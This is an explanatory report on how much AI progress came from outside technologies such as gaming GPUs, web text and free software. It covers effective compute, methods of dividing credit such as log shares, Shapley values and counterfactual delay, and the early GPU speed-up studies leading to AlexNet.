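# How Much AI Progress Came from Technology Built for Other Purposes

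## What counts as progress, as a spillover and as ungoverned

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) rests partly on technology that people built for other reasons. Video-game players paid for the graphics chips on which researchers trained many of the early deep neural networks. Writers, forum users and programmers put text, images and code on the web for one another. The first very large data centres ran search engines and online shops, and companies and volunteers gave away much of the software. AI developers later used all of it. Economists call a benefit a spillover when it reaches people who neither paid for the activity that produced it nor were its intended users.

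How much AI progress came from technology built for other purposes depends on the period and the definition of progress. This matters for forecasting, because forecasts based only on AI companies' spending and research may leave out something that drove past progress. It also matters for compute governance, meaning rules that control AI through chips, data centres or the amount of computing used in training.

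### Training a neural network

A neural network is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the calculation takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made that token more probable, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token, so the penalty is 0 if *p* is 100% and about 4.6 if *p* is 1%. The average penalty is called the loss, and training is the process of reducing it.

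*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the result as a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor of a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces. Those techniques mostly come afterwards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates pretraining, the process above, from post-training, in which developers refine the model on chosen examples or reward it for good answers.

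One training run with good public records shows why training a model takes chips, data, software and buildings with power. Apertus is an open language model from Switzerland with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies to a dozen open models, estimates the number of arithmetic operations as six times the weights times the tokens. For each weight and token, it counts roughly two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. This gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus. The developers' technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴.

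The main run took about six million hours of work by graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and that manufacturers first sold for drawing images. By this reference's own calculation, a single GPU would have needed almost 700 years. The developers estimate that 4,096 GPUs can do it in about 90 days, which requires software that splits up the calculation and coordinates the chips. The chips use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and water from Lake Lugano cools them. By this reference's rough estimate, a person writing a thousand words a day would need some 30 million years to produce the 15 trillion tokens of data, so no developer could have commissioned that much new text. Apertus is not large by current standards. According to Bengio and colleagues, the biggest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025.

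### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes two ways to estimate it. One is to count the operations from the design of the network, as above, and the other is to multiply the hours of chip time by the speed of the chip. The second method requires a guess at how busy the chips were, and for older models Epoch AI often had to assume 10% of full speed. The same assumption for Apertus, whose chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would give about a third of the true figure (own calculation). Errors of that size are tolerable when compute grows by factors of thousands, but much less so when comparing two neighbouring years.

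Such counts normally cover only the final training run. For the Olmo 3 models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports 1.49 million GPU-hours for all the final runs and another 4.9 million, on a weaker type of chip, to generate artificial training text. Neither figure includes failed experiments or trial runs.

Algorithmic efficiency has also improved, meaning that developers need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet beat it on a range of tests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define this improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new training method needs only *C*/*f* operations to match what an old one achieves with *C*, the gain is *f*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)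 considers both the reduction in compute needed for a given capability and the increase in capability when compute is held fixed.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency triples every year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 needs only about 1,000 two years later. The training compute of the largest models has also risen about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. Combined with a 9-fold gain in efficiency, that would raise effective compute about 225-fold (25 × 9). With 2022 methods, matching the largest training run of 2024 would therefore take about 225 times the compute of the largest run of 2022.

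The tripling is the shaky part. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold a year. Anson Ho, reviewing the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), found figures from 1.1 to 300, and settled on a best guess of about ten once post-training counts too, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. Here is the same two-year example under four of these rates (own calculation):

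| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training compute after two years | Efficiency after two years | Effective compute after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 25× | 4× | 100× |
| 3× | 25× | 9× | 225× |
| 6× | 25× | 36× | 900× |
| 10× | 25× | 100× | 2,500× |

The hardware is identical in every row, but its share of the total differs greatly from row to row. Any estimate of how much progress came from chips has this uncertainty, whether it is a log share (the logarithm of one factor's growth divided by the logarithm of total growth) or a counterfactual delay (how much later a result would have come without one input).

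A deeper problem is that the two factors are not independent. An earlier estimate was that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find this gain by experiment. They took a small modern network, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an older type of network, the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. The advantage grew with the size of the run, reaching 29-fold at a stricter performance target. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Two changes contributed 88% of it (in logarithms): the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models,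 and a better balance between network size and amount of data.

I would not lean hard on the 88%, since the experiments stopped around 10¹⁸ operations and the extrapolation runs to 10²³.

If the same algorithmic idea yields larger gains in larger training runs, then cheap hardware raises measured efficiency as well as compute, and a tally that attributes all efficiency gains to "algorithms" gives chips too little credit. Gains from better data may also be counted as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's Ho suspects that most of the efficiency gains come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the inability to separate such causes as one weakness of any efficiency measure.

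Effective compute is nonetheless this report's main proxy for progress. It puts hardware and ideas on one scale, goes back to 2012, and can be split into factors. Test scores do none of this well, because models soon reach the top of each test and researchers have to switch to another.

It misses a good deal, most of all post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year from pretraining alone and more than thirtyfold with post-training included. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes almost all of OpenAI's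 progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A share calculated for one of these periods would be wrong for the other.

Benchmark results can also overstate how useful and reliable AI systems are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests. Results depend just as much on the required success rate. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems completed half of software tasks lasting just over two hours, but achieved an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes, though newer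 models have since surpassed these figures. New abilities can also arrive abruptly. Models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, with no matching jump in compute.

### What economists mean by a spillover

Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, an essay first published in 1992, complains that economists confuse two different things called spillovers. In the first, an industry buys a product for less than its full value. Computers, for example, improved enormously, but competition kept their makers from charging for the whole improvement, so buyers got the rest of the benefit. Griliches regards this as a problem of measuring prices correctly. In the second, which he considers the only true knowledge spillover, researchers in one industry borrow ideas from researchers in another. Camera makers and scientific instrument makers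 may buy little from each other and still learn a lot from each other's work.

The broader definition at the start of this section includes both. A laboratory that trained a network on gaming cards had to buy them, but gamers had already paid for most of their development. The difference still matters for policy because a seller can raise the price of a chip and a government can block its sale, but a published idea or a free program is hard to take back once thousands of people have copied it.

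Griliches also gives two warnings about numbers. The first is that a total return can be mistaken for an annual one. He had calculated early on that public research on hybrid corn returned about seven times its cost, and readers took this for a return of 700% a year, when the annual rate was nearer 40%. The second is that case studies of spillovers tend to pick inventions that succeeded. That objection applies fully to AI, where everyone remembers the graphics chip but few people list the technologies that didn't help.

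Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg added the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies*. Such a technology spreads through many industries, keeps improving, and makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Their examples are steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors. Better chips make new uses worthwhile, and the added sales pay for further improvements. A buyer in one industry thus helps buyers in all the others, without intending to or being paid for it. Game players could come to finance a tool for AI research in roughly this way.

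### Three tests for each case

The later cases each have to answer the same questions, for a stated period.

1. **Who paid for it?** What counts is where most of the money came from at the time, including money from ordinary customers.
2. **For what purpose?** What counts is the use that the payers and makers had in mind, whatever use came later.
3. **Did any rule at the time consider its effect on AI?** A law, a regulator's decision or a funder's condition would count, provided it took that effect into account.

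The first two answers determine whether an input is outside or AI-specific. An outside input had another purpose, and others paid for most of it. An AI-specific input was created or bought mainly to develop or run AI. The third answer determines whether the input was ungoverned, meaning that when it arose, no decision or rule governing it took its effect on AI into account.

A technology can be publicly funded and closely managed and still be "ungoverned" in this sense, if the rules it developed under did not deal with AI. One example is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins that opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Biologists wanted it in order to compare structures and share results. Governments paid for most of it, in the United States through the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health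 and the Department of Energy. Journals and funders came to insist that scientists deposit their structures, and curators checked the entries. While most of the archive was taking shape, its rules dealt with the quality and sharing of biological data, not with AI. Decades after it opened, Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.

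Legal regulation alone does not make a technology governed in this sense. A power station that opened in 1975 needed permits and often sold its electricity at prices a public commission had approved, but none of those decisions had anything to do with neural networks. The date of a rule also matters. US regulators have considered AI when controlling exports of advanced chips since 2022, but those rules could not govern a chip sold in 2012.

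## Turning "share of progress" into a number

Classifying an input as outside or AI-specific does not show how much it contributed. Suppose better hardware made a laboratory's training runs 3 times larger, and better algorithms made each operation 4 times as productive. Effective compute then rose 12-fold, from 1 unit to 12. With the old hardware it would have reached only 4 units, a loss of 8. With the old algorithms it would have reached only 3, a loss of 9. These losses add up to 17 units, more than the entire gain of 11, because the two improvements multiplied each other and the part of the gain that required both is counted twice. The arithmetic does not determine how to divide the credit for that part.

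The "share of progress" therefore depends on the measure used. The main candidates are log shares, Shapley values and counterfactual delays, which can give quite different values for the same history.

### Log shares

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so ln 12 = ln 3 + ln 4. If total growth *G* is the product of several factors, then for a factor that grew *g*-fold:

log share = ln *g* / ln *G*

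Hardware's threefold improvement accounts for ln 3 / ln 12 = 44% of the progress, and the fourfold improvement in algorithms accounts for ln 4 / ln 12 = 56%. Equivalently, a 12-fold rise is about 3.6 doublings, and hardware supplied 1.6 of them. The shares always add up to 100% and do not depend on which improvement came first.

The 88% of efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced to two changes is a log share. In their extrapolation, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer made training 352 times as efficient, a better balance between network size and data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6. The log shares are 72%, 16% and 12%. Dropping the improvements that make up the 12% share would cut efficiency to 1/2.6 of its final level, a loss of 62% (own calculation). A log share is therefore often very different from how much efficiency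 would be lost without an improvement.

### Shapley values

A log share needs a growth factor, which is undefined for an input that started from zero, such as a dataset that did not exist at the start of the period. The Shapley value still works in such cases because it only compares results with and without each input. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide winnings among cooperating players. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

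To calculate it, add the inputs one at a time and note how much the result rises when each one joins. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For two inputs A and B, where *v* is the result that a given set of inputs achieves:

Shapley value of A = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

Take chips and training text, and assume that neither is any use alone but that together they produce a model worth 100 points.

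| Order | Chips add | Text adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips first, then text | 0 | 100 |
| Text first, then chips | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

Removing one input at a time gives a different result. Without chips the model loses all 100 points, and without text it also loses all 100, so each input gets 100% of the credit and the total is 200%. Medical statistics have the same problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites figures for the share of oesophageal cancer deaths that would not occur without each of five risk factors, including smoking (39.1%) and alcohol (31.8%). The five shares add up to 115.8%, without counting any other causes.

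The same error can go unnoticed when the total is below 100%. Lee and Wu also attributed 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two in combination, and 34.7% to neither. Removing smoking would prevent 46.8% of deaths, and removing betel quid would prevent 45.6%. The sum, 92.4%, looks plausible, but it counts the combined effect twice, and the two habits together account for only 65.3% (own calculation). Lee and Wu report the combined effect separately instead of splitting it between the two habits. Accounts of AI progress could do the same where chips and algorithms reinforce each other.

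When inputs can replace each other, removal gives them too little credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which either Newton or Leibniz would have invented without the other. Removal therefore gives each of them zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each half. Sempere also considers a job at an organisation with three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The Shapley value gives the organisation 75% of the credit and each applicant about 8%. By the same logic, a chip with several good rivals would earn less credit than a chip with none.

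A serious weakness of Shapley values is that they depend on how the inputs are grouped. In another of Sempere's examples, a government vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them essential, the charity's credit drops to about 45,000, though nothing about the vaccinations has changed. Suppose an AI model needs graphics chips, web text, data centres, free software and a research team, and is worthless if any one is missing. Each of the five gets 20%, so the four outside inputs together get 80%. If they are counted as a single input, "outside technology", their share falls to 50% (own calculation).

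The choice of scale also affects the shares. In the 12-fold example, Shapley values in plain units give hardware 45% and algorithms 55%, close to the log shares. But if hardware improves 1,000-fold and algorithms 10-fold, the log shares are 75% and 25%, while the Shapley shares in plain units are 55% and 45% (own calculation). Applying the Shapley method to the logarithm of the result gives exactly the log shares. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values because the formula they fitted to image-recognition results was not a simple sum or product. They repeated the calculation on a second scale, a sensible check for anyone using the method, and their results held up.

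### Counterfactual delay

Counterfactual delay expresses an input's importance in time. If progress reached some level at date *T*, and would have reached it at date *T*′ with the input missing, the delay is *T*′ − *T*. In the simplest case, losing the input divides the level by *f*, and growth otherwise continues at *g*-fold a year:

delay = ln *f* / ln *g*

Suppose that the best substitute for the GPU had delivered a tenth as much computing per dollar and that budgets had stayed the same. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the delay would be ln 10 / ln 5, or 1.4 years. If it only doubled each year, the delay would be 3.3 years (own calculations). The formula leaves out other effects of lacking GPUs, which are speculative but could easily matter more than what it includes. For example, engineers might have built a rival chip sooner, or slower progress might have attracted less money.

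Economic historians have argued over guesses of this kind about American railways since the 1960s. Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) challenged most historians' view that railways were indispensable by comparing the actual cost of moving farm goods with the cost of moving them by water and wagon. According to a review essay by the economic historian Lance Davis, Fogel's result implies that the United States without railways would have reached the income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March 1890, a delay of three months.

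A technology's measured contribution depends heavily on what people would have done without it. In one estimate for shipments within regions, Fogel calculated that national output would have been 2.8% lower without railroads if canals and roads had stayed as they were, but 1.2% lower if people had built more canals and improved the roads.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates a far larger loss. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, it finds that US productivity in 1890 would have been 25% lower without the expanded rail network, against 2.7% or 3.2% in earlier work. At any steady rate of growth, a 25% loss takes about ten times as long to make up as a 2.7% loss (own calculation). The model includes the benefit of railways letting firms expand that had been producing too little, which estimates based only on freight savings leave out. Much of the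 gain also comes from a larger national population, so the result changes if the population is assumed to be the same without the railways. Since estimates for railways differ about tenfold despite good records of freight rates and harvests, we shouldn't expect an estimate of the delay without GPUs to be accurate to the month.

Fogel's measure, the social saving, is the fall in cost multiplied by the quantity people buy after the fall. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains that it exaggerates the benefit of very large price falls because people would have bought less at the old price. If demand halves whenever the price doubles, then after a tenfold price fall the gain to buyers, as economists normally measure it, is only 26% of the social saving. After a hundredfold fall it is under 5% (own calculation from Leunig's formula). Computing has become cheaper by much larger factors over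 the decades. Pricing a current training run at 1990 computing costs would therefore produce an enormous and nearly meaningless number, since no one would have paid that much for the run.

Leunig also contrasts the counterfactual approach with growth accounting, which adds up what each technology contributed to growth and is similar to the log share. Growth accounting implicitly assumes that the money and people behind a technology would otherwise have been idle. A counterfactual subtracts what they would have achieved elsewhere, so its figure is smaller.

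### Starting stocks, start dates and double counting

An input can be indispensable and still have a log share of zero. Suppose output equals text times chips, text stays at 1,000 units, and chips rise from 1 unit to 100. Chips then account for ln 100 / ln 100 = 100% of the growth and text for ln 1 / ln 100 = 0%, although there would be no output without text. Web text is partly like this. Much of it already existed when developers began training on it, and training sets then grew partly because developers collected more of the existing text. Data grew rapidly if we count the tokens used in training, but counting all the text in existence would show less growth and give more of the credit to whoever gathered and processed it.

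The start date can change the result just as much. Suppose that chips improve 10-fold from 2012 to 2016 and 2-fold from 2016 to 2020, while spending on them rises 2-fold and then 10-fold. Better chips have a log share of 50% for 2012 to 2020, but 23% for 2016 to 2020. Published estimates also depend on the start date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used Shapley values to divide up improvements in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Algorithms account for about 19% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 7% if the starting point is a 2018 transformer.

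The choice of baseline can even determine whether there is any efficiency growth to divide into shares. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers of one fixed design, trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over a plainer transformer stays at a factor of two. The apparent growth comes only from the extra compute, since the LSTM falls further behind in larger runs.

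A simpler kind of double counting involves chip prices. Suppose a chip's speed stays the same while its price falls from $3,000 to $1,000, and a laboratory raises its budget from $3 million to $12 million. It can now buy 12,000 chips instead of 1,000, so its computing power rises 12-fold. An analyst can split this growth into a 3-fold gain in price-performance (the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys) and a 4-fold rise in spending, or record it as a 12-fold rise in the number of chips. Listing the 3-fold gain and the 12-fold rise as separate factors counts the price drop twice and implies 36-fold growth. Comparing the product of the factors with the measured total catches this mistake.

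The laboratory may have raised its budget because chips had become cheap enough to make large experiments worthwhile. Some of the 4-fold rise in spending would then also be due to cheaper chips, but log shares can't be used to work out how much.

Surveys of expert opinion have the same difficulty. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers estimated how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. On average, they thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. The averages were fairly similar across the five inputs, but individual answers varied widely.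 Funding pays for researchers and datasets, and researchers produce the algorithms, so the five answers overlap and cannot be read as shares of progress. An unexpectedly large number of respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

### A statistical study of AI's inputs

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to relate AI progress to its inputs over about five decades. They used a standard formula from economics:

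*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

Here *Y* is AI output, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people doing the work, and *A* is a productivity term that captures everything else that affects output. The exponent α is an elasticity, so if α is 0.2, 1% more computing power raises output by about 0.2%.

To estimate *K*, Douglas and Verstyuk divided each year's US private investment in computers by the price of computing speed, then added up the results, allowing for depreciation. For *L*, they used the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists working in the United States. They measured output in six ways: AI papers, AI patents, scores on a language-modelling test, scores on an image-recognition test, the ratings of chess programs, and their own index, which draws on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

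Douglas and Verstyuk based α on employees' pay rather than fitting it to the AI data. Pay makes up about 80% of the value added by firms in scientific research and development, so they gave labour a weight of 0.8, leaving α = 0.2 for computing. This value explains why papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing power per dollar doubled about every two. With α = 0.2, it takes five doublings of computing power per dollar to double output.

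The formula fits all six series reasonably well, explaining 66% to 93% of the variation. This is weaker support than it sounds, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will correlate, and the language-modelling series has only nine data points. The test-based measures also grew much faster than the formula predicts, with the index doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's portion of all computing was rising.

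An input's share of progress depends on how much it grew as well as on its elasticity, so computing power with an elasticity of 0.2 can account for much more than 20% of progress. If computing power grows 32-fold in a decade and the workforce grows 1.5-fold, computing multiplies output by 32^0.2 = 2 and labour multiplies it by 1.5^0.8 = 1.38. Computing's share of the growth in log output is then 68% (own calculation, with invented growth figures). This is how Douglas and Verstyuk can call cheaper computing the dominant driver and also argue that people underrate the importance of researchers.

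The study cannot separate outside from AI-specific inputs. Its computing series covers all private investment in computers, including machines that did payroll or ran websites, and the study assumes that AI always used the same fraction. But Douglas and Verstyuk also report that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, which is evidence against that assumption. The workforce figures also include people who never worked on AI. The formula has no term for web text or free software, so *A* includes their contribution, along with that of everything else the formula omits. Separating outside from AI-specific inputs therefore requires examining the history of each input.

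### Choosing a measure

Log shares are the natural choice for dividing up the growth of effective compute over a stated period, because spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency multiply together. They also suit forecasts, which depend on which factors have been growing and whether they will keep growing. But log shares miss inputs that everyone depends on but that did not grow, so a forecaster has to check separately that those inputs will stay available.

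Shapley values are better for sharing credit among inputs that are useless apart, provided that the list of inputs is published with the result. They can mislead a decision-maker, though. In one of Sempere's examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so choosing the higher value correctly leads them to fund the separate projects. But once one donor has irrevocably paid into the joint project, the other can add 15 units by joining it or 10 by funding a separate project. The Shapley value is still higher for the separate project, so choosing by it would now produce less benefit.

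Compute governance mostly involves choices of the second kind. The text, software and existing chips are already available, and a government deciding whether to restrict the next generation of chips needs to know how long developers would take to find a substitute. The relevant measure is this counterfactual delay, preferably given as a range, with the assumed substitute named. Losing a chip with a log share of 40% might delay progress by many years if nothing could replace it, or by a few months if a rival was nearly ready.

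## Tracing graphics chips from video games to neural networks

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known outside input to AI. By 2013, researchers had used a dozen gaming cards to train a network at a scale for which Google had used a thousand ordinary computers. To estimate how long AI would have taken without GPUs, we need to compare them with a substitute. The obvious one is the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs most programs on a computer. Published estimates of the GPU's speed advantage over the CPU in this period range from about 3-fold to more than 100-fold.

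### Why one chip suits both jobs

A game stores a scene as a mesh of triangles. To draw it from the player's viewpoint, the computer writes the position of each corner as a list of four numbers and multiplies the list by a matrix, a 4 × 4 grid of numbers that encodes where the camera is. This takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions per corner, and the matrix is the same for every corner of an object. The computer then works out a colour for each pixel on the screen, again mostly by multiplying and adding, and it rarely needs the result for one pixel to calculate another.

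A layer of a neural network does the same kind of arithmetic with larger matrices. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get each output, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs requires a million multiplications. Training programs usually process a batch of examples together, so the inputs form a matrix too. Calculating the corrections to the weights takes more matrix multiplications. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications but involves only 2*n*² input numbers. If *n* is 1,000, the chip uses each number 1,000 times. This reuse helps a great deal because fetching a number from memory is often slower than multiplying it.

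*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), written by engineers at Intel, the leading maker of CPUs, explains how CPUs and GPUs differ. A CPU devotes much of its area to finishing a single task quickly, for example by guessing which instruction will come next. Games do not need this, because a single pixel can be late as long as the whole frame is on time. GPU designers could therefore fill the chip with simple arithmetic units and let it work on other pixels while one pixel waited for data. The Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 such units and could read 141 gigabytes a second from its memory. Intel's Core i7-960 had four much more elaborate cores and could read 32 gigabytes a second.

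### From shaders to CUDA

Early graphics cards could only carry out a fixed sequence of drawing steps. Game developers wanted their own effects, such as rippling water, so from 2001 card makers let them write short programs called shaders, which the chip runs once for every corner of a shape or every pixel. A chip flexible enough to run shaders could calculate things other than colours.

At first, scientists had to express their calculations as drawing tasks. They stored their numbers as the colours of an image, wrote a shader that combined them, told the card to draw a rectangle, and read the answers off the pixels. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) mentions two groups that ran neural networks this way in 2005. The code was hard to write and debug, and the gains in speed were fairly modest.

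Buck, Foley and colleagues at Stanford University extended the programming language C in *Brook for GPUs* (2004) so that a programmer could write an operation once and apply it to a long stream of data. Their software translated these programs into graphics commands. Buck's doctoral thesis, *Stream Computing on Graphics Hardware*, developed the general case for treating a graphics chip as a stream processor. The idea also had roots in scientific computing, and Buck had worked on Merrimac, a Stanford design for a supercomputer that processes streams.

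Public money paid for part of this research. The Stanford University Graphics Lab's *BrookGPU* page, which does not mention AI, lists the project's goals as demonstrating general-purpose programming on GPUs, providing a useful tool, and studying stream programming.

Buck went on to Nvidia and worked on CUDA, which the company released in 2007. CUDA lets people program the chip in a language close to C, without reference to triangles or pixels. Nvidia built the circuits for it into ordinary gaming cards, so a student could use the card already in a desktop computer. Game players therefore helped pay for CUDA, although most of them never used it directly.

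### How much faster the cards were

Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled examples, on a GTX 280 graphics card in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). Their first problem was moving data. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time went to arithmetic and the rest went to transfers between the computer's main memory and the card. They therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches.

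One version of their abstract gives a speed-up of up to 55 times over a dual-core CPU, and another gives up to 70. The full paper's measurements support the higher figure. The speed-up rose from 12.9 times for the smallest network to 72.6 times for the largest, which had 45 million weights. For that network, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took almost 35 hours. The speed-up was only 9.4 to 10.1 times for networks in which each unit connects to a patch of the image rather than all of it, because their matrices are smaller.

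Some of the 70-fold gain probably reflects a poor CPU result. The third network size that Raina and colleagues tested had 8.8 times as many weights as the second. The GPU took 7.5 times as long on it, roughly in proportion, but the CPU took 31 times as long, for unclear reasons. If the CPU's time had risen in proportion to the number of weights, the speed-up for the third network would have been about 19 times instead of 68 (own calculation).

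The choice of baseline matters even more in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009). Scherer and Behnke measured speed-ups of 95 to 115 times on a GTX 285 for convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over a whole image. Their CPU program ran as a single thread, so it used only one of the processor's four cores. CPUs of that generation also had instructions that handle four numbers at once. If the program used none of these, a perfectly tuned version could have been up to 16 times faster, which would cut the GPU's lead to 6 or 7 times (own calculation).

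Cireşan and colleagues used the extra speed to improve accuracy. They trained a plain network with a decades-old method, but made it unusually large and fed it a continual supply of distorted images of handwritten digits. It misread 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method, which was more complicated. The largest network took 114.5 hours to train on a GTX 280, which they said ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU. At that ratio, a CPU would have needed about 190 days (own calculation). Within a year the group had moved on to convolutional networks, and *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on two object-recognition tests. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speed-up of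 more than 50 times.

Lee and colleagues at Intel disputed figures of this kind. They ran 14 types of calculation on the GTX 280 and the Core i7-960, with programs tuned for each chip, and found the GTX 280 only 2.5 times as fast on average. It was 3.9 times as fast at multiplying matrices and 2.8 times as fast at convolution, the two calculations most relevant to neural networks. Leaving out the time needed to move data to the card favoured the GPU.

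Intel had an obvious interest in the result. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb objected that Intel had compared a two-year-old graphics card, the GTX 280, with a recent CPU. That is a fair complaint about graphics cards in 2010, but Raina and colleagues used the same card, as did Cireşan and colleagues for their 40-fold figure. Researchers without chips to sell also had doubts. After tuning three scientific calculations for both kinds of chip, Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues (2010) threw what they called a small "wet blanket" on the enthusiasm in *On the limits of GPU acceleration*.

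| Experiment | Graphics card | CPU baseline | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raina and colleagues, fully connected networks | GTX 280 | Two cores, tuned matrix software | 13 to 73 times |
| Raina and colleagues, locally connected networks | GTX 280 | Two cores, tuned matrix software | 9 to 10 times |
| Scherer and Behnke | GTX 285 | One thread | 95 to 115 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues (2010) | GTX 280 | "Standard" processor | About 40 times |
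| Lee and colleagues, matrix multiplication | GTX 280 | Four cores, tuned | 3.9 times |
| Lee and colleagues, convolution | GTX 280 | Four cores, tuned | 2.8 times |

Still, most researchers did not have Intel's engineers to tune their CPU programs, so a gaming card and a few months of CUDA programming may well have given them a 40-fold gain. The comparison with tuned CPU code is a better guide to what would have happened without GPUs, because researchers would then have had a strong reason to tune their code.

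*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 gaming cards. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The cards' memory and the training time limited the network's size, and the researchers expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

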